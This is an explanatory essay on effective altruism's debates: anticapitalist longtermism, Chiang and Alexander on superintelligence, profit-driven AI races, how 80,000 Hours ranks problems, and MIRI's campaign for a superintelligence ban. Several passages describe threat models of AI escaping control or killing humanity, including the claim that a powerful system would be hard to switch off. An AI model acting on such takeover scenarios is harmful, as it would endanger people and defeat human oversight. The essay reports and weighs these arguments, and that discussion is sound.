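Venkatesh supports the second premise with Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, about ten thousand times the number of people now alive. He does not need their claim that the far future matters more than anything else. He also avoids a common doubt about longtermism, that nobody can predict what a single donation will do in a thousand years, because his argument is about an economic system, which affects far more than a donor can.

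Future people can't buy anything today, so companies have little reason to consider them. An owner might still plant trees that people will want in 300 years, because she can sell the forest to someone who can sell it again, and so on until the trees are felled. Venkatesh replies that a war or revolution could break this chain of buyers, and that some of the things future people need most can't be sold. Human survival is what economists call a public good, because if one person has it, everyone does, whether or not they paid. He imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invents something that makes extinction less likely. Alphabet profits from using it only if it costs less than Alphabet's shareholders would pay for their own safety, since everyone else gets the protection free. By the same reasoning, the company could profit from a mildly useful AI that made extinction more likely,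 because most of the danger would fall on other people.

Investors also discount the future, valuing a dollar next year at less than a dollar now because a dollar now can earn interest. Venkatesh uses a rate of 1.7%, the average return on long-term American government debt over thirty years after inflation. At that rate, $100 a century from now is worth about $19 today. Part of the interest compensates investors for risks that needn't harm society, such as a peaceful revolution that abolishes private capital. He argues that society as a whole need only allow for the chance that it won't survive to enjoy the benefit. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics put that chance at 0.1% a year, which would make the same $100 worth about $90 today.

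The comparison exaggerates the difference. Stern applied 0.1% to wellbeing. When he discounted money, he also assumed that future people would be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar, which brought his rate to about 1.4%. At that rate, the $100 is worth about $25, not far above the investors' figure. Small differences in the rate still compound over the periods that longtermists care about, so a benefit a thousand years away is worth nineteen times as much at 1.4% as at 1.7%.

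The economist Tyler Cowen defends capitalism by arguing that growth compounds, so the fastest-growing economy does most for distant generations. Venkatesh answers that scientific discoveries and fossil fuels arrived during the same centuries as capitalism, and historians can't easily separate their effects. Growth also can't continue forever. MacAskill has calculated that if the economy grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth has also brought factory farming and nuclear weapons. Venkatesh concludes that it is unclear how capitalism, growth and long-term value are related. That is enough to block Cowen's argument, though it doesn't show that a slower-growing economy would be better.

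Effective altruists who discussed the paper had few objections to its weaker conclusion. One said that economists who want to tax pollution would call their position well-regulated capitalism rather than anticapitalism. Since Venkatesh treats capitalism as a matter of degree, a carbon tax or a safety law for AI companies counts as a small step away from it. So many effective altruists are already anticapitalists in his weaker sense, even if they dislike the word.

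The stronger conclusion also assumes that capitalism produces a powerful class of owners, who can lobby politicians, buy newspapers and move their investments elsewhere. Workers and voters sometimes defeat them, as they did over child labour, but future people can't strike or vote. Venkatesh doesn't expect generous capitalists to solve the problem, and notes that Sam Bankman-Fried funded candidates running against democratic socialists. Even a sincere executive who refused to release a dangerous AI would lose investors to less careful competitors, and the board would replace her. Venkatesh sees the same pressure on AI developers who fear what they are building but continue because their competitors do.

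He is less sure that another system would do better. He can point to successful production outside capitalism, since governments already provide schools and fund research that takes decades to produce benefits. But elected politicians also neglect people who can't vote. He answers that some voters care about future generations and can act on that concern, whereas competition punishes owners who put anything ahead of profit. He does not design an alternative, and he admits that one might have its own flaws or be so hard to achieve that longtermists should pursue modest reforms instead.

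Venkatesh reaches an anticapitalist conclusion by reasoning that longtermists accept, which weakens the claim about method. But his argument doesn't tell a donor what to fund. He compares economic systems, while a donor needs to know how far another million dollars would move a country from one system to another. He doesn't estimate this, and Srinivasan would doubt that anyone could.

### Superintelligence as a picture of capitalism

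In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists who warned about AI were describing their own companies. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that would cover the world in strawberry fields in order to pick more strawberries. Chiang remarked that such a machine does what every technology start-up would like to do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He added that it lacks insight, the ability to notice that one has been carried away in pursuit of a goal.

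He then argued that a superintelligence need not behave like this. It could just as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician proving theorems that no human can follow. He thought technologists always imagine a ruthless machine because of their experience of ruthless business. They had made "a devil in their own image", a phrase that Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes.

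Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted Chiang's comparison between companies and superintelligent AI but argued that it supports the fear of AI that Chiang had used it to dismiss. Evolution selects for reproduction, companies for money and politics for electability. These processes don't select for the other things people value, even when the people involved care about them. Facebook's staff know that its users enjoy friendships offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligent AI could similarly know what people value and have no incentive to act on it.

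Alexander also denied that the idea came from Silicon Valley, since Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before technology executives took it up. Even if executives had invented it, we couldn't judge from their motives whether it was true. He pointed out that many Hollywood stars campaign about global warming, and that the film industry's scandals are no evidence about the climate.

Alexander's reply defeats the argument from motive but barely addresses Chiang's point that a superintelligence might take many forms. Commenters on his blog answered that an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use resources that people need, and that a thousand harmless machines would not protect anyone from a dangerous one. Other readers thought Alexander had misjudged the essay, which they took to be mainly about capitalism, and Chiang's later remarks support them. He told the journalist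 Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Someone can believe this about most technologies and still think that AI carries an additional danger.

### Profit and the race to build AI

In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued from the left that the pursuit of profit makes an AI catastrophe more likely. He writes that an obedient AI able to do most human jobs would be the worker capitalists dream of, because it would need no wages or breaks and could never join a union. He argues that companies therefore have an enormous incentive to build one, even when they believe it might be disastrous. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction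 or a similar disaster from advanced AI at 10% or more. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

Lovely also cites profit in reply to people who say we could simply unplug a dangerous AI. He argues that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence by then, and that switching it off might be harder than closing the New York Stock Exchange. Companies already resist weaker controls. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, and Lovely wrote in Jacobin that a technology industry pressure campaign was responsible. The episode fits Venkatesh's claim that owners will resist rules that protect the future.

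An effective altruist who replied to Lovely agreed that competition for profit makes safety harder, but doubted that other systems would do better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States did. It was also no more careful. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The Chinese state sets many of the country's priorities for AI and directs some of the investment, seeking security and national power as well as growth.

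Lovely conceded that socialist countries would also feel strong pressure to build advanced AI, and said the philosopher David Chalmers had told him the same. But he thinks a government has more reasons to hesitate, because it might gain economic and military strength from AI but lose stability and public support, while a company mostly considers the savings on labour and can leave others to bear the risk. He added that the leading AI developers are all corporations. Another participant argued that private ownership speeds up AI development because investors expect to profit from buying huge numbers of chips, whereas officials in a planned economy would gain little personally from buying them.

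The Soviet examples show that a country can develop dangerous technology recklessly without capitalism, but not that profit is unimportant to the companies now building AI. States and companies have different reasons to race, and removing one set of reasons would leave the other. If capitalism mainly affects how fast AI is developed, as Lovely's critic accepts, it still matters a good deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

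Rationalists had an account of this kind of race before Chiang or Lovely wrote about it. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander used Moloch, a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for competition that forces people to sacrifice what they value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his off will earn $999, while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they are back to earning nothing.

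Alexander counts capitalism as one source of such traps, along with arms races and evolution. The fish farmers needn't be greedy, and they would face the same problem if they were villages or governments. His account covers both the executive who releases a dangerous AI because her competitors will and the state that builds one because its rivals might. Critics are mistaken when they say that rationalists ignore destructive competition, but they can fairly complain that Alexander doesn't single out capitalism, the form of it that now pays for AI.

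The larger disagreement is over the remedy. Alexander hoped eventually for a superintelligence that shared human values and was powerful enough to end such competition. A socialist can object that companies would have to build it under the same competitive pressures it was meant to remove. The fish farmers could more simply make filters compulsory and fine anyone who switches one off. An equivalent rule for AI would have to bind governments as well as companies, so it would not be enough for one country to abolish private ownership or regulate its companies.

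## How effective altruists rank the world's problems

Neither capitalism nor inequality is among the eight main problems that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers adviser, thinks most need additional people. War between great powers comes fourth and climate change last. The order was the same in March and June 2026:

1. Loss of control of advanced AI
2. AI-enabled concentration of power, in which a dictator or small group uses AI to seize control and keep it
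3. Engineered pandemics
4. War between great powers, including nuclear war
5. Factory farming
6. The suffering of wild animals
7. Global health
8. Climate change

80,000 Hours ranks the top three problems as nearly tied in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its careers guide. It separately lists "emerging priorities", most of them connected with AI. These include whether digital minds deserve moral consideration and the danger that economic competition will gradually push people out of important decisions.

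80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is partly wrong. The lower rankings rest mainly on older research, because since April 2025 the organization has focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can.

### What one more worker can do

Climate change is last on this list because 80,000 Hours thinks one more person can usually do more good elsewhere, not because it thinks climate change matters little. Its staff announced in 2024 that climate change had left the top group, in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*. They also wrote there that climate change should receive more money than it does, and that they were not telling people who already worked on it to change careers.

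An enormous problem can still rank low if other people are already doing the most useful things about it. Immunising children is one of the most effective ways to improve health in poor countries, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may find a better opportunity elsewhere. The ranking therefore depends on what everyone else does, and 80,000 Hours says it would need a totally different list if everyone followed its advice.

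The same reasoning explains why effective altruists first chose to work on poverty abroad rather than at home. The United States spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, and about 40 million Americans are poor by its official measure. Rich countries together give less than $200 billion a year in aid, and about 800 million people live in extreme poverty. That comes to roughly $42,000 for each poor American and less than $250 for each of the world's poorest people.

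80,000 Hours estimates that a person can do about 100 times as much good by working on the best health programmes in poor countries as by working on a typical social problem in a rich one. The world's poorest people have about a twentieth of the income of the American poor, so an extra dollar is worth roughly 20 times as much to them. Choosing the best health programmes instead of typical ones multiplies that benefit by perhaps five. As a check, 80,000 Hours compares the $3,000 it takes to save a child's life through an effective charity with the $1 million or more that rich countries will spend to save one of their own citizens.

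This is why the list omits inequality within rich countries but includes the gap between rich and poor countries under global health.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

It is hard to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do against a problem as large as malaria or nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the estimate into three parts. Open Philanthropy first proposed this approach, and 80,000 Hours developed it with researchers at Oxford.

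| Factor | Question | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good would it do to solve the whole problem? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | If people doubled their efforts, how much of the problem would they solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How little are people already spending on it? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

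Multiplying the three gives the quantity that a donor wants to know:

**good done / extra dollar = (good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)**

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Someone choosing a career can replace the extra dollar with an extra year of work.

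Suppose people spend $100 million a year on a disease. Eliminating it would add a million years of healthy life, so eliminating 1% of it would add 10,000. Doubling the spending would eliminate a tenth of the disease, so at that rate a 1% increase would eliminate 0.1% of it. That increase would cost $1 million and add 1,000 healthy years (10,000 × 0.1), or one healthy year for every $1,000.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion would then achieve as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, so an extra dollar would do 100 times as much good when added to the smaller budget.

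The assumption of diminishing returns suits bed nets better than politics. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has enough supporters to win a vote, so the last few can matter more than the first. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns sometimes increase but thinks this is unusual across a whole problem. Srinivasan objects that effective altruists treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. This objection is strongest for campaigns that need many supporters, because a person who joins early may look useless unless others follow.

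People may also neglect a problem because they can do little about it. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way, and very few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think preventing it is extremely hard. The formula accounts for this through tractability, but *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the movement's forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight without much justification. It is tempting to decide close comparisons by budget because budgets are easier to measure than the chance of future success.

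Tractability used to be a looser, qualitative score. After the revision described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, it meant the share of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. That share might be from 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one.

Comparing the scale of problems requires an exchange rate between different kinds of good. In a table of scores, 80,000 Hours treated a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction as equal to gaining a billion years of healthy life every year, roughly the value of ending extreme poverty. It treated a cut of a tenth of a point as equal to curing cancer. Anyone who thinks these rates overvalue avoiding extinction by a factor of ten would divide the estimated benefit of working on AI or pandemics by ten. 80,000 Hours described the rates as extremely uncertain and admitted that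 it had not fully explained them.

In 2016 the scores published by 80,000 Hours implied that AI risk was more than a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The organisation later stopped publishing scores. It explained in a forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, that its views had not really been based on the calculations, which had also suggested a misleading precision. Critics who suspect that one spurious number put AI first are therefore probably wrong. But the formula is not evidence for the ranking either, because it only defines what the staff are trying to judge.

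### Climate change against engineered pandemics

Suppose that solving climate change and preventing engineered pandemics would do the same amount of good, and that doubling the effort would solve the same share of each. Scale and tractability are then equal, and only neglectedness differs. If climate change receives ten times as much money, an extra dollar spent on pandemics does ten times as much good as one spent on climate change.

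In 2024, 80,000 Hours put climate finance at $1.265 trillion a year, roughly ten times the funding for pandemics. On its current list, it says that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, 1/500th of what climate change gets. The advantage of working on pandemics has apparently grown fifty-fold.

The ratio changed because 80,000 Hours counted different things, not because spending on pandemics collapsed. In the United States alone, biodefence spending grew from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. Other figures that 80,000 Hours has published give different ratios again.

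| What counts as spending | Climate change | Pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $6–10 billion | $1 billion | 6–10 |
| Government money and grants, very roughly | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| All climate finance and all biosecurity | $1.265 trillion | $130 billion | 10 |
| All climate finance and work on worst-case pandemics | $1.6 trillion | under $10 billion | over 160 |
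| The comparison on the current list | not stated | $1–2 billion | 500 |
| All climate finance and only the best-targeted pandemic work | $1.6 trillion | under $100 million | over 16,000 |

The $1.265 trillion comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, whose estimate for 2019/20 was about half as large. The $130 billion for biosecurity is an estimate posted on the movement's forum in April 2024, and most of that money is government spending.

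80,000 Hours gives no source for the $1–2 billion. The figure may come from the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, who made a similar guess early in the COVID-19 pandemic in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. He wrote that the world was spending billions a year, but that this was worth only about $1 billion after a "guesstimated quality adjustment" for money that went to the wrong things. 80,000 Hours now credits him with a wider range of $1–10 billion. The 1/500th fraction also implies that climate change receives between $500 billion and $1 trillion, less than either total 80,000 Hours gives elsewhere. With a total of $1.6 trillion, the fraction would be between 1/800th and 1/1,600th.

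There is good reason to adjust the pandemic figure, because much of the $130 billion pays for vaccines against known diseases or for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Neither would help much against a new engineered virus. But it would be unfair to adjust only the pandemic figure. Climate finance includes private investment, some of it from companies that would build solar farms for profit even if they didn't care about the climate. In its framework, 80,000 Hours recommends counting only the efforts of people deliberately working on a problem and allowing for the rest under tractability. The rough totals for government money and grants come closer to that rule and bring the ratio back to 10.

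The high and low ratios can both be right, because they apply to different spending. If only $1.3 billion of the $130 billion would help in the worst case, a dollar spent the way biosecurity money usually is would do a hundredth as much to prevent that case as a dollar aimed at the neglected work. A donor who funds the neglected work can use the higher ratio, but should compare it with climate spending aimed just as well, at a policy or technology that most funders ignore. 80,000 Hours itself warns that a narrow problem such as malaria will usually look more pressing than a broad one such as global health, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by redrawing the boundaries.

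The size of the neglectedness ratio matters more when the problems also differ in scale and tractability. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is plausibly more tractable than pandemics, because falling emissions give campaigners a clear sign of success. If climate change were ten times as tractable and equal in scale, it would match pandemics as a priority if pandemics were 10 times as neglected, but would still be fifty times behind if they were 500 times as neglected. 80,000 Hours also thinks pandemics are the larger problem, since an engineered one could kill more than 90% of humanity. At its most cautious, it says pandemic prevention is at least five times as neglected as climate change. If the ratio is only five, the ranking depends on judgements about scale and tractability that can't be settled by comparing budgets.

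### Which assumptions put AI first

80,000 Hours says that four of the assumptions behind its list are probably the most important and controversial. It expects AGI to transform the world, possibly soon. It focuses on existential and other catastrophic risks because they are so large. It holds that future generations matter. And it is willing to recommend work that may well achieve nothing, as long as the expected value is high.

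For someone who rejects all four, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. Rejecting concern for animals as well might put global health first. But someone who cares only about human beings now alive, and still expects AGI to transform the world by 2030, would plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top. The forecast about AGI therefore matters more to the ranking than longtermism does. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* calls the organization's focus on AI "a significant bet" and accepts that other problems might be more promising if AI stopped advancing or turned out less dangerous than its staff think.

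The case for working on AI risk for the sake of people now alive also draws on neglectedness, since AI risk receives less than 1% as much money as global health. If the two problems were equally large and equally tractable, an extra person would do about 100 times as much good working on AI risk than on global health. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk is larger, especially if future people count, but less tractable. It also distrusts very large differences between problems, because the highest estimate is likely to be an overestimate. Even so, it considers a hundredfold advantage plausible.

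80,000 Hours also estimates how many lives a single career could save. By its count, 10,000 people who together lowered the risk from AI by 1% would save 80 million lives, or 8,000 each, perhaps 20 times what someone could save by earning to give for global health. The answer depends on what "1%" means. Saving 80 million of the world's eight billion people requires cutting the risk by a full percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. If the 10,000 people removed only a hundredth of a 10% risk, they would save eight million lives, or 800 each, which is only about twice as many as the donor. Nobody has a good way to tell which result, if either, is realistic.

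None of these changes would put climate change first. A critic who persuades effective altruists to give up longtermism may move them towards malaria or factory farming rather than climate change. To rank climate change much higher, they would have to think it more likely to end civilisation, or think AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons less dangerous. They could also give weight to justice, since the countries that will suffer most from warming have generally done least to cause it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that injustice but leaves it out of its ranking, which considers only total welfare. Crary objects to this omission.

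### Why fund several causes at once?

People who accept the list don't all have to work on the problem ranked first. As more people work on a problem, the best opportunities run out, and someone who explores an unfamiliar problem may discover that it deserves more attention. Personal fit could also easily outweigh a difference in rank. 80,000 Hours says that a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better.

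A large foundation may also spread its money because it doubts the moral assumptions behind its own ranking. Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, made this case in a 2016 essay on what he called worldview diversification. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a particular kind of giving. For example, someone who wants solid evidence of benefits to people now alive will favour bed nets. Someone who gives substantial weight to animals may prefer campaigns against battery cages, and a longtermist may prefer AI safety. More research can't easily settle how much a chicken or a future person matters. Karnofsky proposed putting significant money behind each worldview the foundation found highly plausible.

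Diminishing returns are part of the argument for dividing money between causes. Suppose a foundation has $200 million and thinks two worldviews are equally likely to be right. If a worldview is right, the first $100 million spent on its top cause does 10 units of good. The next $100 million does only 4, because the foundation has already paid for the best projects. If the foundation gives everything to one cause, it has a 50% chance of doing 14 units of good and a 50% chance of doing none, so the expected value is 7. If it splits the money equally, it does 10 units of good whichever worldview is right.

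The argument stops working when one worldview implies that its causes do vastly more good than another's. Suppose longtermists claim that a grant for AI safety does 1,000 times as much good as a grant of the same size for malaria. Even if the foundation gives them only a 10% chance of being right, the AI grant is worth 100 times as much in expectation. Returns on AI safety spending would have to fall very steeply before it made sense to buy any bed nets. A foundation that simply maximised expected value could therefore give nearly all its money to the causes of the worldview with the highest estimates.

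Karnofsky's appeal to fairness avoids this result. He asked, in effect, what people with different worldviews would agree to if they did not know which of them would control the money. Each might prefer a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing. He also saw practical benefits in working on several causes, because a foundation that does so builds up knowledge and staff in each and can change direction if it changes its mind.

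Worldview diversification responds to the fear that one enormous number will crowd out every other concern, but the funder must still decide which worldviews deserve a share and how large each share should be. Crary could ask for a share for movements against injustice. A funder who refused would need a better reason than the movements' low score on a measure of welfare, because Crary rejects that measure.

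## Why some rationalists campaign on extinction alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focus on a single cause. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Their reason is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their view is the closest to the one critics attribute to the whole movement.

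### If everyone is about to die

Some rationalists argue that if superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone soon, nobody can solve slower problems such as poverty without first preventing that. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical account, describes the danger as one that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". People would have to prevent it in advance, because a superintelligence would act too quickly for anyone to respond. AlgorithmWatch also describes the optimists' version, in which a friendly superintelligence delivers fusion power and environmental problems resolve themselves. Someone who expects either outcome soon has a reason to treat climate change as secondary.

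Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to cause human extinction. Fiona Hill, a former White House official who praised their book, says they believe a superintelligence would have no need for humanity and ample capacity to eliminate it. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. They compare AI development to half a dozen companies enriching uranium as fast as they can because more enriched uranium makes their nuclear plants more profitable, though at some unknown level of enrichment a plant will ignite the atmosphere. They consider AI more pressing than bioterrorism partly because nobody is investing in engineered viruses on the scale that companies are investing in AI.

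How much the risk of extinction devalues other work depends on its probability. Suppose a climate policy will pay off in fifty years. If there is a 95% chance that AI kills everyone before then, the policy has a twentieth of the value it would have in a safe world. If the chance is one in ten, as Toby Ord estimates, it keeps nine tenths of that value. A campaign that cut the risk from 95% to 90% would double humanity's chance of survival, and with it the expected value of every such policy. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would raise that value by less than 6%. Either campaign would save, on average, 400 million of today's eight billion people. The claim that everything else must wait therefore depends on an estimate about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky's. People who share Ord's estimate may still put AI first, but they have to compare it with other problems, as 80,000 Hours does.

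The case for campaigning on extinction also depends on whether people can reduce the risk. If nobody could prevent the catastrophe, money would do more good buying bed nets to ease people's remaining years than funding any campaign about AI. Yudkowsky comes close to believing that nobody can prevent it. In 2023 he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposals, and added, "I expect that we all die." He makes the proposals anyway because countries might still adopt them.

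He and Soares deny that people should ignore other issues, and say only that "this issue must be dealt with". Many who warn of extinction don't rank it above everything else. ControlAI's campaign page, *Extinction from AI*, relies on a 2023 statement in which leading researchers and company heads called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

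### What Yudkowsky wrote about nuclear war

Critics who think rationalists take war too lightly often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, written after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development. He proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. The countries in the agreement would track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

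He then wrote that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Allied nuclear powers, he wrote, should also be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. The headline states his priority bluntly but fairly, since he would choose a nuclear war over extinction. The report of a nuclear threat is wrong. He explained on Twitter that he had proposed conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other country. He supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

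He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so bombing a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He thought governments should announce such a policy well in advance because, in his view, both world wars began when countries were unclear about what would make them fight. When accused of calling for violence, he replied that all law ultimately rests on force. He had been frank about the harm the policy could do so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great.

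Suppose, for illustration, that a strike carries a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. On average, it would kill 5% of the people now alive. Counting only them, the strike is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Yudkowsky would think a strike could easily do that. On Ord's estimate, a single strike would have to remove more than half of the risk from AI, which is hard to believe if another country could build the same system a year later. Counting future generations makes the strike look much better, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild.

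Opponents of militarism such as John Horgan might welcome a ban that applied to armies, but Yudkowsky's would depend on countries being ready to go to war to enforce it.

### A name for one danger

Campaigners against extinction from AI have had trouble naming their cause. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, says they adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. The author thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with practical work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Some later preferred "AI alignment" or "existential safety", to distinguish the danger of extinction from other safety problems.

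Yudkowsky promoted a deliberately clumsy alternative, "AI notkilleveryoneism", that nobody could mistake for a campaign about biased algorithms. The label was in use by May 2023, when Worley (2023), in *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, welcomed the new freedom to discuss the danger and wondered whether people could now also admit how hard the problem was. The word has not caught on widely, and some people who work on the problem avoid it because they aren't confident that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would kill literally everyone.

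In 2024 Yudkowsky told Semafor that most people working on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk (*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He guessed that they were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to stop that work. But people worried about extinction had themselves broadened the term "AI safety", which counts against his guess. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any discipline, whatever its name, that deals only with existential risks from advanced AI.

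The broad term "AI safety" did cause political problems. Early safety work on language models often dealt with racial and gender bias, which made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to dismiss "AI safety" as woke, along with worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some people now say "AI security" instead. But a narrower concern doesn't protect people from partisan attack, because Trump's allies attacked effective altruists in 2026 for fearing an AI takeover.

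### The case for a single demand

MIRI's reasons for campaigning on a single demand are tactical. How to campaign against extinction is a separate question from whether it matters most. People who think it does might still talk about jobs if that won more support, and a campaign with one demand might include someone who cares about many problems.

MIRI used to favour technical research. In 2022 Yudkowsky told effective altruists who had hopes for policy to start with something easier, a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He later said he was still not very optimistic about policy, but no other option was left. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said policy and communications would probably come before research.

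In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians usually compromise, and MIRI feared that compromise would make a ban useless. It thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. Many other groups were already compromising, and MIRI wrote that many of their staff agreed with it in private but softened their message in public. For the time being, MIRI also asked for an "off-switch", controls that would let governments halt dangerous development if they later chose to. It does not want the ban to last forever, and thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI.

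Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, rejects the advice to campaign instead on job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. He argues that people notice when campaigners press a point the campaigners themselves consider secondary. He also thinks politicians don't need the milder version. At one dinner, when guests worried about AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AIs that improve themselves until they can wipe out humanity, perhaps within three years. Rules about deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar dangers to that one.

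The argument about honesty applies only to people who hide what they think, so a campaigner who sincerely fears both unemployment and extinction can talk about both. But Soares's openness protects him from the charge that the movement uses poverty as bait. His evidence about politicians is weaker, because it comes from private conversations that he selected.

He and Yudkowsky also worry about losing supporters. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, they respond to people who want the campaign to also oppose AI art and robotic weapons. They urge anyone who cares about those issues to work on them separately, so that people who disagree about such weapons can still oppose superintelligence together. They point out that the two sides in the Cold War cooperated to make nuclear war less likely, even though each thought the other a terrible threat.

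A wider agenda might drive away people like Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who endorsed their book. He doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. He would be unlikely to join a campaign that also opposed military AI.

### Would jobs and fairness bring in more people?

In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, behind job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article that argues for a broader movement. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, attended the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Among other things, the protest demanded that chief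 executives commit to a pause if everyone else did too.

John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, shares MIRI's main fear but not its tactics. He told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and wants campaigners to approach parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres. Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, calls such worries symptoms. He sees the disease as a group of unaccountable billionaires and executives trying to concentrate power, and thinks people who fear extinction are fighting the same thing from another angle. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on effective altruism's forum, also argues that people should form coalitions against the AI companies, whichever harm they fear.

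Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns against turning AI safety into an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints. He thinks legislators would drop the part about existential risk. Measures that draw crowds, such as a halt to new data centres, may also be poor policy, and a badly run movement could waste the field's reputation for expertise. Transformer answers that a concern at the bottom of the public's list may need allies to get into a law at all. But the poll is weaker evidence for this than Transformer suggests, because people can worry more about their jobs and still support a ban on superintelligence. McCoy himself says that their focus on present troubles "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

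Unions and MIRI can oppose the same companies and still need different remedies. A law making employers retrain the workers they replace would do nothing about superintelligence. The worldwide halt to more powerful models that MIRI demands would protect some jobs, though not those that existing models can already do. Unions therefore have more to gain from MIRI's demand than MIRI has from theirs, and they may expect something in return for their support.

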